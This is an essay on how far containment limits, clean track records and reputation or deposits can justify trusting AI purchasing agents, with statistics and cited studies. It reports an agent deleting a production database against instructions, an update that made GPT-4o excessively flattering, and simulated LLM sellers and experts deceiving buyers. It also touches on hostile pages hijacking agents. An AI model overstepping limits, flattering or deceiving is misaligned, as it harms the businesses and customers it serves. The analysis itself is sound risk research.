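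A better limit can sometimes solve the problem. Yue's email service could have let the agent move messages to a folder for her to empty later. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged an instruction not to touch the database, but nothing enforced the freeze. Removing the agent's permission to change the database would have prevented the damage without delaying any work, since nobody was supposed to be making changes.

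Another solution is to separate reading from acting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find a month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker. The manufacturer could similarly have one model read each seller's page and return only a price, then use ordinary code to compare the prices. A hostile seller could still lie about the price but couldn't give the purchasing agent instructions.

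This protection makes the agent less useful. If a seller's page shows that a glove is out of stock and lists a replacement, a model that can return only a price cannot pass this on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their designs rule out agents that can do arbitrary tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds the same trade-off between strong guarantees and flexibility.

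It may also be impossible to write the rules in advance. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that nobody debugging a program knows beforehand which files they will need to read or change. They argue that an agent's plan and permissions often have to change as it works, and that a language model will have to make some of the security decisions, with strict limits on what it can see and decide. The operator then has to predict how reliable that model will be. Xiang and colleagues also warn that existing tests can make rigid designs look more useful than they are. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, only six of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way.

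David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of a language model. This is sometimes right, and a good track record wouldn't change that if attackers could keep trying until they succeeded. But an operator who refuses every task with an unacceptable worst case will also give up some valuable work where failure is very unlikely.

### The other side of the sale

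The buyer's cap protects the seller much less than the buyer. ATXP notes that a seller can check that an agent has $5 in its account before dealing with it, which gives some assurance that the agent can pay. The seller still doesn't know whether the company authorized the order or will dispute it later.

Sellers can set limits of their own, such as shipping only after receiving an irreversible payment. But this moves the risk to the buyer, who may pay for gloves that never arrive. If the buyer pays on delivery instead, the seller may ship the gloves to someone who refuses to pay. A third party could hold the money until the gloves arrive, but then both sides have to trust it, and it has to decide who is right if they disagree about what was in the box.

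The essay argues for containment but doesn't rely on it alone. It proposes that counterparties check a signed certificate of the agent's limits and the reserve behind them, and also ask whether the operator is reputable. It gives little weight to an agent's reputation but more to the operator's, because the operator will still be there after a failure and others can hold it responsible.

Commitments to other parties, such as the three-year cleaning contract, are also a problem for the operator. Chen treats them as harder to insure than large payments, because a budget does not let the operator reverse them. Chen's system either approves them or refers them to a person.

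### Where limits are enough

Suppose the manufacturer wants an agent to sort copies of last year's invoices by supplier. The agent works in a sandbox without network access and can't change the originals, and a clerk can check each batch against the company's ledger. The clerk takes 30 minutes to sort a batch by hand and two minutes to check one, so sorting 100 batches by hand would take 3,000 minutes. If the agent gets 10% of batches wrong, the clerk spends 200 minutes checking and 300 minutes redoing the failures, 500 in total. If it gets 1% wrong, the total is 230 minutes.

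The more reliable agent is still the better choice, but the company can start with either one without knowing anything about its past. Ignoring the small cost of running the agent, the company will save time as long as the agent gets more than about 7% of the batches right. This only works because the task meets all the conditions. If the clerk couldn't check the results, for example, mistakes might stay in the accounts until an auditor found them.

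### What shoppers say they would accept

Many consumers say they would let an agent spend only a small amount. *Before they check out*, a 2026 report by the payment company Ecommpay, found that 44.3% of 1,756 people surveyed in the UK, France, Germany, Spain and Italy would limit an agent's spending to €100 or less (£100 in the UK). According to Ecommpay's *The agentic commerce trust gap*, another 21.3% would not let an agent spend anything, and only 6% would allow a single transaction above €500. The company dates the survey to April 2025.

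The report also states that just 13.9% want agents to complete purchases for them. Albu (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, describes this as the share who would trust an agent to do so, but someone might trust an agent to buy shoes and still prefer to buy them in person. In its own summary, Ecommpay lists completing a purchase, even with the shopper's approval, as the least attractive of the services it asked about, which suggests that the figure partly measures how appealing people find the service.

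When Ecommpay asked what would persuade people to use an agent, 37.1% chose approval before each purchase, 29.8% chose easy refunds and 25.5% chose spending limits. Only 7.6% said a trusted brand would give them confidence. These answers fit the argument for containment, although a familiar brand is not the same as evidence that a particular agent works well.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. The Paypers' *Checkout.com survey shows Brits embrace AI for shopping tasks* reports that 40% of people in a UK survey were comfortable letting an agent spend up to £200 on purchases they found boring, such as groceries and phone bills. In Ecommpay's survey, the UK was the most reluctant of the five countries, and 32.2% of people there would not let an agent spend anything. Checkout.com and Ecommpay both sell payment services, and Ecommpay uses its results to argue that payment companies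 should provide the controls that make people trust agents. Its survey is reasonable evidence of which limits shoppers find acceptable in principle, but they might behave differently at a real checkout. Their answers also don't show how often an agent would waste their €100.

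## How much does a clean record prove?

A clean record of n tasks is good evidence that an agent fails on fewer than about 3 in every n tasks of the same kind. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent has placed 1,000 orders without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But 1,000 orders are far too few to show that it fails only once in 100,000, let alone never. Even the 0.3% figure depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents, for example that the agent placing orders today is the same one that placed the first 1,000.

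### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and one failure doesn't change the chance of another, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n tasks in a row without a failure. An agent that fails on 1% of orders therefore has a 37% chance of completing 100 orders without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

To turn a clean record into a limit on p, statisticians usually find the failure rate at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

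(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Orders without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 days |
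| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.7 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 82 years |

An agent with 1,000 clean orders might fail on 0.2% of orders or on almost none, because the record only puts an upper bound on the failure rate and can't distinguish these cases well. A single failure weakens the evidence less than people may expect. One failure in 1,000 orders raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%, and one failure in 10,000 gives a bound of 0.047%, much lower than the bound for a clean record of 1,000. Short records are more likely to be clean, so a buyer who insists on a clean record may end up choosing the agent with the shortest history.

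The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. This is different from a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below the bound. To work out that probability, the company also has to decide what it believed about the agent's failure rate before the record began.

### What the company believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics combines an earlier belief, called a prior, with new results. For failure rates, a convenient way to write the prior is a beta distribution, which has two numbers, a and b. They work roughly like failures and successes that the company has already seen. If the agent then has f failures and s successes, the company adds them on, and its expected failure rate becomes:

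(a + f) / (a + b + f + s)

Three companies might look at the same clean record after starting from different priors:

| Starting belief | Before any orders | After 10 clean orders | After 1,000 clean orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.10% |
| Similar agents fail on about 10% of orders (a = 2, b = 18) | 10% | 6.7% | 0.20% |
| Similar agents fail on about 1% of orders (a = 1, b = 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

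After ten orders, the estimates differ by a factor of nine, entirely because of the priors. A new agent's estimate therefore depends much more on which other agents the company compares it with than on whether its first few orders went well. After 1,000 orders the estimates are much closer, but the company that began with a = 2 still expects about twice as many failures as the other two. It will continue to do so however long the clean record gets, and the estimates would converge only if the agent failed on some orders.

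Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used the same reasoning to ask how far to trust a new product because its maker's earlier ones had worked. If we know only that all n earlier products succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a vendor whose five earlier agents were all reliable, that is 6/7, so the sixth has a 1-in-7 chance of being unreliable. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

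They also found that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only even odds of running for another 1,000, if nothing else is known about it. The result for orders is nearly the same. Starting from a = 1 and b = 1, an agent with 1,000 clean orders has a 91% chance of completing the next 100 without a failure, a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of completing the next 9,000. A company about to give its agent much more work should expect failures it hasn't seen before.

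### Telling two agents apart

It takes many more orders to show that one agent is better than another than to show that either is fairly good. If one agent succeeds on 99% of orders and the other on 99.5%, the second fails half as often, but both fail so rarely that the difference may not show up in their records. After 200 orders each, there is roughly a 40% chance that the worse agent's record is at least as good as the better one's.

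A standard formula gives the number of tasks that each agent needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 4,700 orders per agent, and one agent would fail on about 47 of its orders and the other on about 24.

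If the manufacturer splits ten orders a day between the two agents, the comparison takes more than two and a half years. At $500 a failure, the worse agent would cost it about $11,750 more than the better one over that time. Both vendors would probably have replaced their agents long before the comparison finished.

About 100 orders each would usually be enough to distinguish an agent that fails on 1% of orders from one that fails on 10%. But distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05% takes about 47,000 orders each. So when a marketplace ranks its best agents by success rate, their order will often be due to luck.

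### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, one failure would be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

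Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

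Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could do the necessary testing in about 1.3 years. A purchasing agent is also slow, so its vendor could test it on many thousands of simulated orders. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than producing it. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the method of marking the answers are reliable. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how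 much evidence people can collect.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they work among strangers and their makers keep changing them. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

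Less severe failures are more common, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than the reported human one. The mileage needed also depends on the standard. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different test of fatal-crash safety and found that fleets in the US and China would need only millions of miles, while those in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion.

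The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and that this was still too little to analyse fatal crashes separately. It was enough to analyse more common kinds of crash, and Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

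Even after millions of miles, a record of no serious crashes can prove very little on its own. According to Waymo, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. If crashes happen independently, a driver no better than average would have a 30% chance of covering that distance without such a crash.

### When the agent changes

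An agent's record helps predict its behaviour only if the agent stays much the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. ChatGPT was not placing orders, so the case doesn't show how much an update might raise a purchasing agent's failure rate, but excessive agreeableness would be a bad trait in an agent that deals with pushy sellers.

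Updates also limit how much a record can show. If the vendor updates the agent every three months and the company places ten orders a day, each version handles only about 900 orders. If only the current version's orders count, the upper bound never falls below 0.33%, even after ten years. An operator can sometimes stay on a fixed version of a model, but developers eventually retire old versions, and the websites the agent visits will change anyway.

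After an update, the company can count each old order as a fraction of a new one instead of discarding the whole record. If the agent had 1,000 clean orders before the update and 100 after it, full credit for the old orders gives an upper bound of 0.27%, and no credit gives 3%. Counting five old orders as one new order gives the equivalent of 300 new orders and a bound of 1%. *AgentReputation*, a reputation system for AI agents proposed by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), would similarly give more weight to recent results. The weakness of any such method is that someone has to choose the fraction. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and this seems at least as true of two versions of a language model.

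The company could instead estimate the chance that the update broke something. Suppose its agent failed on 0.1% of orders before the update, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version fails on 5%. The expected failure rate is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Almost all of the expected failure rate after an update comes from the chance that the update is bad, so a longer record from before it would barely help. But if the new version completes 100 orders without a failure, the chance that it is bad falls below 0.1%, and the expected failure rate returns to about 0.1%. After an update, a short run of new orders can therefore be better evidence than years of old ones. A short run is less likely to reveal a small increase in failures, because a version that fails on 0.5% of orders still has a 61% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

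Littlewood and Strigini saw the same danger in repairs. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. When a vendor announces a fix after a failed order, its customers have reason to hope the fix works, but they will need new orders to find out.

### Small orders and large ones

A long record can contain very little evidence about the tasks that matter most. The purchasing agent's 1,000 clean orders might break down like this, with some orders in more than one row:

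| Part of the record | Clean orders | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Orders from sellers new to the company | 200 | 1.5% |
| Orders in which a seller tried to manipulate the agent | 20 | 14% |
| Orders above $2,000 | 10 | 26% |

For the smallest groups, the bounds come from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the rule of three gives slightly high values. If each failed order above $2,000 costs the company at least $2,000, the record can't rule out an average loss of about $520 per large order, even though the overall failure rate looks tiny. The company also may not know how many sellers tried to manipulate its agent.

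An agent's small orders should count for something when judging whether to trust it with a large one, because it uses much the same skills to buy a $3,000 compressor as to buy toner. But they should count for less than large orders would, and how much less is hard to estimate. A large order may involve a deposit, a bank transfer or negotiated terms that the agent has never handled, and it is more attractive to fraudsters. Whoever controls the agent may also have been deliberately behaving well until a large order came along.

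Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate record for each type of work. In their example, a customer needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, according to automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, as judged by experts. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. Their system would ignore the debugging and choose the second, because only that agent has strong evidence about audits. This is sensible, but 30 audits are few, and the agent's true success rate on audits could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to the mid-90s. Separate records are more relevant but shorter, so a platform that divides work too finely will have almost no evidence about any type of work.

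A company can treat part of a job as new even after a long record, as Waymo did with freeways. Its cars had driven 68.6 million miles in the Phoenix area by the end of 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway service there and in other cities to fix how the cars dealt with construction sites, as Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports. Federal data listed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, but the company evidently did not take that as proof that its cars could handle the sites.

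### Pooling records across copies

One company may need 82 years to collect 300,000 orders, but 1,000 companies using the same agent can collect them in a month. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) makes the same point about cars. A distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years to drive would take 10,000 cars six weeks. Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper to produce than cars, so pooling their records is probably the best way to get strong evidence about rare failures.

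However, the copies don't all do the same job. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives an overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, but the rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Purchasing agents may vary even more, because each operator can write its own instructions and connect its own tools.

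A company can allow for this by using the pooled record as its prior. If the agent fails on 0.1% of orders across all its users, the manufacturer could start with a prior worth 1,000 orders (a = 1, b = 999). If its own copy then fails on three of its first 200 orders, its estimate of the failure rate rises to 0.33%. With a weaker prior worth 100 orders (a = 0.1, b = 99.9), the same three failures would raise it to about 1%. The weaker prior is better if the agent's results differ a lot from one company to another. A customer who sees only the overall average can't measure that variation, though a vendor can.

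Pooling also does little to reveal failures that hit every copy at once. A thousand agents working for 30 days produce 300,000 orders but cover only one month of changes in the outside world. If no shared failure happens in that month, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the daily chance of one. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days without a shared failure, or more than eight years, regardless of how many agents were running.

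Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Many switches had run for a long time with an excellent record, but they shared a flaw in recently updated software that let trouble at one switch spread to the others.

Failures can also cluster within one company. If the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders in 20 batches of 50, and the orders within each batch are nearly identical, it has faced closer to 20 different problems than 1,000. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of orders by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the batch size and r measures how strongly results within a batch are correlated, from 0 to 1. Even if r is only 0.1, the 1,000 orders count as about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises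 from 0.3% to 1.8%.

### Failures that nobody counts

A record can be clean because the agent didn't fail or because nobody noticed when it did. If the company notices a fraction d of failures, the upper bound becomes about 3/(n × d). With 1,000 apparently clean orders and only 30% of failures noticed, the bound is 1% instead of 0.3%. For some failures, d is close to zero. The company will notice if the toner doesn't fit but may never discover that the agent paid 8% too much.

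Even official crash records are incomplete, because people don't report many minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock put the reported crash rate for human drivers at 190 per 100 million miles, but the true rate may be nearer 382. Clubic reports that Waymo adjusts its human comparison figures for injury crashes by 32% to account for underreporting. Without that adjustment, Waymo would look less safe by comparison. An AI agent's record may instead overstate its reliability, because the operator who reports the failures often benefits from having few of them.

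Using a second agent to check the first can help, but less than it might seem. If each fails on 1% of orders and their failures are independent, both fail together on 1 order in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is usually too hopeful, even for programs that different teams wrote separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of failing on the most confusing 2% of orders and never fails on the rest. Each still fails on 1% of orders overall, but both fail on 0.5%, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Two agents built on the same model may share even more of their mistakes.

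A record can also look cleaner than it is because some problems haven't been reported yet. If suppliers and card companies have 60 days to raise a dispute, an order placed yesterday can't be counted as clean yet. At ten orders a day, 600 of the latest 1,000 orders can still be disputed. If none of the other 400 were disputed, they support an upper bound of about 0.75% on the dispute rate, at 95% confidence.

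The people who keep the records also have to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before they see the results. Federal crash reports include a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo includes crashes in its comparisons regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame. A purchasing agent's operator might be tempted to blame every late delivery on the seller, which would improve the agent's record without any change in its work.

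Finally, an operator may choose which records buyers see. An agent that fails on 10% of orders has only about a 4% chance of completing 30 without a failure, so 30 clean orders appear to rule out a failure rate that high. But if an operator launches 20 such agents, there is a 58% chance that at least one will complete its first 30 orders without a failure. The operator can advertise that one and retire the rest. An operator with a single agent can similarly delete the agent's failures from its record, and Chishti and colleagues point out that signing the remaining entries doesn't reveal the deletion. Before applying the rule of three, a buyer therefore needs to know how many agents the operator tried and how many orders each one placed, including those that went wrong.

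## When does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

The fear of losing a reputation keeps an agent honest when its operator would lose more future income by cheating than it could gain by cheating once. A track record is both evidence about the failure rate p and an asset, because customers bring more work to an agent with a good record and may stop if it misbehaves. This gives the operator a reason to prevent failures, which can lower p.

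Suppose a small firm runs an agent that buys parts for other companies. The agent holds about $5,000 of its clients' money at any time and earns the firm $100 a week. The firm could move the $5,000 to its own account and disappear. Whether this pays depends on the value of the fees it would give up. Suppose the firm discounts future income by a factor of 0.99 a week, so that $100 due next week is worth $99 today. It may be impatient, or there may be a 1% chance each week that the business will end anyway. If the firm stays honest, its fees are worth:

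100 + 99 + 98.01 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.99) = $10,000

If the theft would shut the firm out of the market for good, it would lose $10,000 to gain $5,000. But the firm may be able to drop its name and return under a new one, which is an identity reset. If it is earning $100 a week again after ten weeks, it loses only:

100 × (1 − 0.99^10) / (1 − 0.99) = $956

Any theft above $956 now pays, including this one.

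| Time until the firm earns $100 a week again | Income lost, and so the largest theft this deters |
|---|---|
| Never | $10,000 |
| One year | $4,070 |
| Ten weeks | $956 |
| Two weeks | $199 |

A more patient firm has little more to lose if it can reset its reputation quickly. If the firm's weekly discount factor is 0.999, permanent exclusion costs it $100,000, ten times as much as before, but a ten-week reset still costs only $996. Fake ratings could shorten the wait further, and *AgentValve* cites measurements showing that scores in Ethereum's agent registries are very cheap to manipulate.

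Reputation also deters less when an operator is about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left.

### Who feels the loss?

In this example, the operator loses the $10,000. An operator who fears that loss can choose a better model, write stricter instructions and check the agent's work. The fear works best against misconduct the operator would have to choose, such as stealing the clients' money. It also gives the operator a reason to reduce mistakes, but it doesn't deter a hostile seller from hijacking the agent, because the seller loses nothing when the agent's rating falls.

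Early evidence suggests that the threat of a bad reputation may have little effect on a language model itself. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play experts and customers in a market where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as in car repair. An expert could charge for an expensive treatment and provide a cheap one that might not work. In only some of the markets, customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before. Over 16 rounds, being recognizable had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. Giving the experts an explicit concern for fairness or for everyone's total gains made fraud rare.

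This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone knew that round 16 would be the last. A selfish expert has no reputation to protect in that round, so customers should expect fraud then whatever happens in round 15. That removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Erlei and Meub's theory therefore predicts that reputation will make no difference among purely selfish players. Human players in similar experiments nevertheless respond to reputation more consistently than the models did.

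Two other experiments support this. *CoopEval* (2026) compared ways of getting language models to cooperate in games where each player can gain by exploiting the others. Telling the models about a partner's past worked much less well than having them play the same partner repeatedly. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, whereas a fear of losing future income would have the opposite effect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. Letting players pay to punish one another raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

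These games are artificial, and an operator can tell its agent to protect its rating, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model will protect its reputation without being told to. A penalty is more likely to work if it falls on someone who can change the agent.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, many players pair off at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

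If names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who breaks the rules then gains 1 point in that round but loses 2 in the next. But if players can freely take new names, a cheater can come back as a newcomer and escape punishment.

The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. This works in theory, but in a large group someone will soon commit one by mistake or for fun, and cooperation will collapse.

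A more robust solution is to make newcomers start at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer has to cooperate and the established player sometimes cheats. Anyone who cheats and changes names faces this disadvantage again, so the resulting loss only needs to be large enough to cancel the 1-point gain from cheating.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round. If dues apply in that round, returning as a newcomer costs 2 points when the other player is established (90% of the time) and 1 point when the other player is also new (10%), because an established player could have cheated that newcomer. The average cost is 1.9 points. If dues apply in a fraction q of rounds, cheating stops paying when:

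0.9 × q × 1.9 = 1, so q ≈ 58%

A newcomer then loses about 0.05 points in the first round on average, instead of gaining 1. The average across the group is 1 − α/(2 − α) points a round, or about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

Honest newcomers get worse terms because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed their names, and treating all newcomers well would reward those cheats too. Friedman and Resnick give examples from real markets. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately, and when strangers trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation has to send first. Similarly, a new purchasing agent might have to work for low fees or accept payment only after delivery.

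Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient than making them pay dues, because dues benefit the established players, while nobody gets the gains from larger jobs that newcomers aren't allowed to do. But their model treats reputation only as a motive for good behaviour and leaves out differences in skill. With AI agents, small first jobs also provide evidence of competence, which could justify the delay in giving them larger ones.

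An entry fee charges dues more directly, but the same fee won't suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine that some players are so wealthy that money matters to them only a hundredth as much as to the others. The fee would have to exceed 100 points to deter a wealthy player from cheating for 1 point. If a tenth of players leave each round, poorer players can expect to earn only about 10 points each in total, so the fee would drive them out.

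They preferred to have an intermediary issue each person a single permanent name for each market. The intermediary could use cryptography to sign the name without seeing it, so it would know who had received a name but not which one. Players could then safely distrust anyone without such a name. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the operator, because an operator allowed one name per agent could get another by launching another agent. Someone would also have to stop operators from borrowing other people's identities.

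### More to lose and more to steal

A better reputation does not always make an agent safer. Suppose the buying firm would have to spend $5,000 on a new company and new accounts to return after a theft. With the $956 in lost fees, stealing would cost it $5,956, more than the $5,000 it could take. If its reputation then improved until it earned $200 a week and held $10,000, a ten-week reset would cost it $1,912 in fees and the same $5,000 in setup costs. That is $6,912, less than the $10,000 it could now steal.

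Gatta and colleagues built a general model of this choice. They describe a reputation by its level, F, and its maturity, M, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These two values determine v(F, M), the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. A good rating attracts more business when a longer record supports it. In their numerical examples, v = √(F × M), so an agent with F = 0.9 handles 0.3 units of business if M = 0.1 and 0.9 units if M = 0.9.

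In each period, the agent (or whoever controls it) either works honestly or steals once and restarts with a worse reputation. Without a deposit, stealing pays when:

θv − r + βV(after theft) > fv − c + βV(after honest work)

Here θ is the share of the entrusted business that the agent can steal, r is the direct cost of restarting, f is the fee per unit of business and c is the cost of doing good work. V is the value of all future earnings from the reputation the agent would have next, and β is the discount factor. The agent chooses its effort level, so the right-hand side uses the level that is best for the agent.

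A better reputation gives the agent more to steal now and more to earn later. If reputations change extremely slowly, an honest agent earns about fv in every period, which is worth fv / (1 − β). The temptation to steal then grows with reputation if θ is greater than f / (1 − β), meaning that the agent can steal more from each unit of business than it could ever earn from it in fees.

Gatta and colleagues' baseline figures are θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and r = 0.05, and a new identity starts with F and M both at 0.01. If β = 0.9, the two choices are worth:

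Honest work: 0.06v / 0.1 = 0.6v

Theft: 0.7v − 0.045

The 0.045 is the restart cost minus the small value of starting again. Theft is more profitable than honest work once v is above about 0.45. The agent with a rating of 0.9 and a short record (v = 0.3) stays honest, but the one with the same rating and a long record (v = 0.9) steals. If β = 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and theft is never more profitable. Frequent customers have much the same effect as patience, because future fees arrive sooner.

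Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and measured the share of possible reputations at which theft is profitable. This share was generally smaller when operators were more patient, and when a theft forced the agent to start again under a new name rather than continue under the old one with a lower rating. In their version of the old-name case, one theft might lower a rating of 0.9 only to 0.81, while a new name starts at 0.01. A rating system that averages a theft with hundreds of good reviews may therefore punish it less than a reset would. An operator that can choose between the two will choose whichever leaves it better off.

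The simple formula becomes less accurate as reputations change faster, and temptation may then increase or decrease as reputation rises. The model also uses illustrative figures and assumes that every theft damages the agent's reputation. If clients detected only half of thefts, the expected cost of a ten-week reset in the earlier example would fall from $956 to $478.

### How a stake changes the choice

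An operator can also put up a stake, a deposit that it loses as soon as someone proves misconduct. Suppose again that the buying firm can return after ten weeks without setup costs. It would gain $5,000 by stealing and lose $956 in fees, so a deposit of a little over $4,044 would make the theft unprofitable. The deposit still works if the firm changes its name, as long as someone else holds the money and the firm can't withdraw it before the misconduct is proven.

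A good reputation reduces the deposit needed to keep an operator honest. With Gatta and colleagues' baseline figures, β = 0.9, slowly changing reputations and a deposit that costs the operator 3% of its value per period, a deposit worth about 8% of the business in hand removes the temptation to cheat at every level of reputation. An operator who cared only about the current period would need to deposit about 61%.

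A deposit also costs honest operators money. A firm that could earn 5% a year elsewhere gives up about $200 a year by depositing $4,044. A new firm that has to borrow the money at 20% pays about $800 a year, or roughly 15% of its annual fees. Like entry fees, deposits may therefore keep out honest firms with little cash, but the problem is milder because firms that behave well get their deposit back.

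Gatta and colleagues found that larger stakes also reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work, because it keeps less of the income from attracting more business. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make an agent with a strong reputation more tempted to steal, because honest work becomes less profitable. In the slowly changing case, this never led an honest agent to steal as long as its fees exceeded the cost of the stake. They did not study stakes that cost more than the agent's fees, and they recommend setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent theft.

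Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated market where copies of GPT-4o bought and sold goods. Sellers knew each product's true quality but could advertise a higher one, and they did so when only ratings discouraged it. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge it. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit minus the fee. This system reduced deception, including when messages put the sellers under financial pressure. The result suggests that models instructed to seek profit can respond to a penalty that the rules make explicit.

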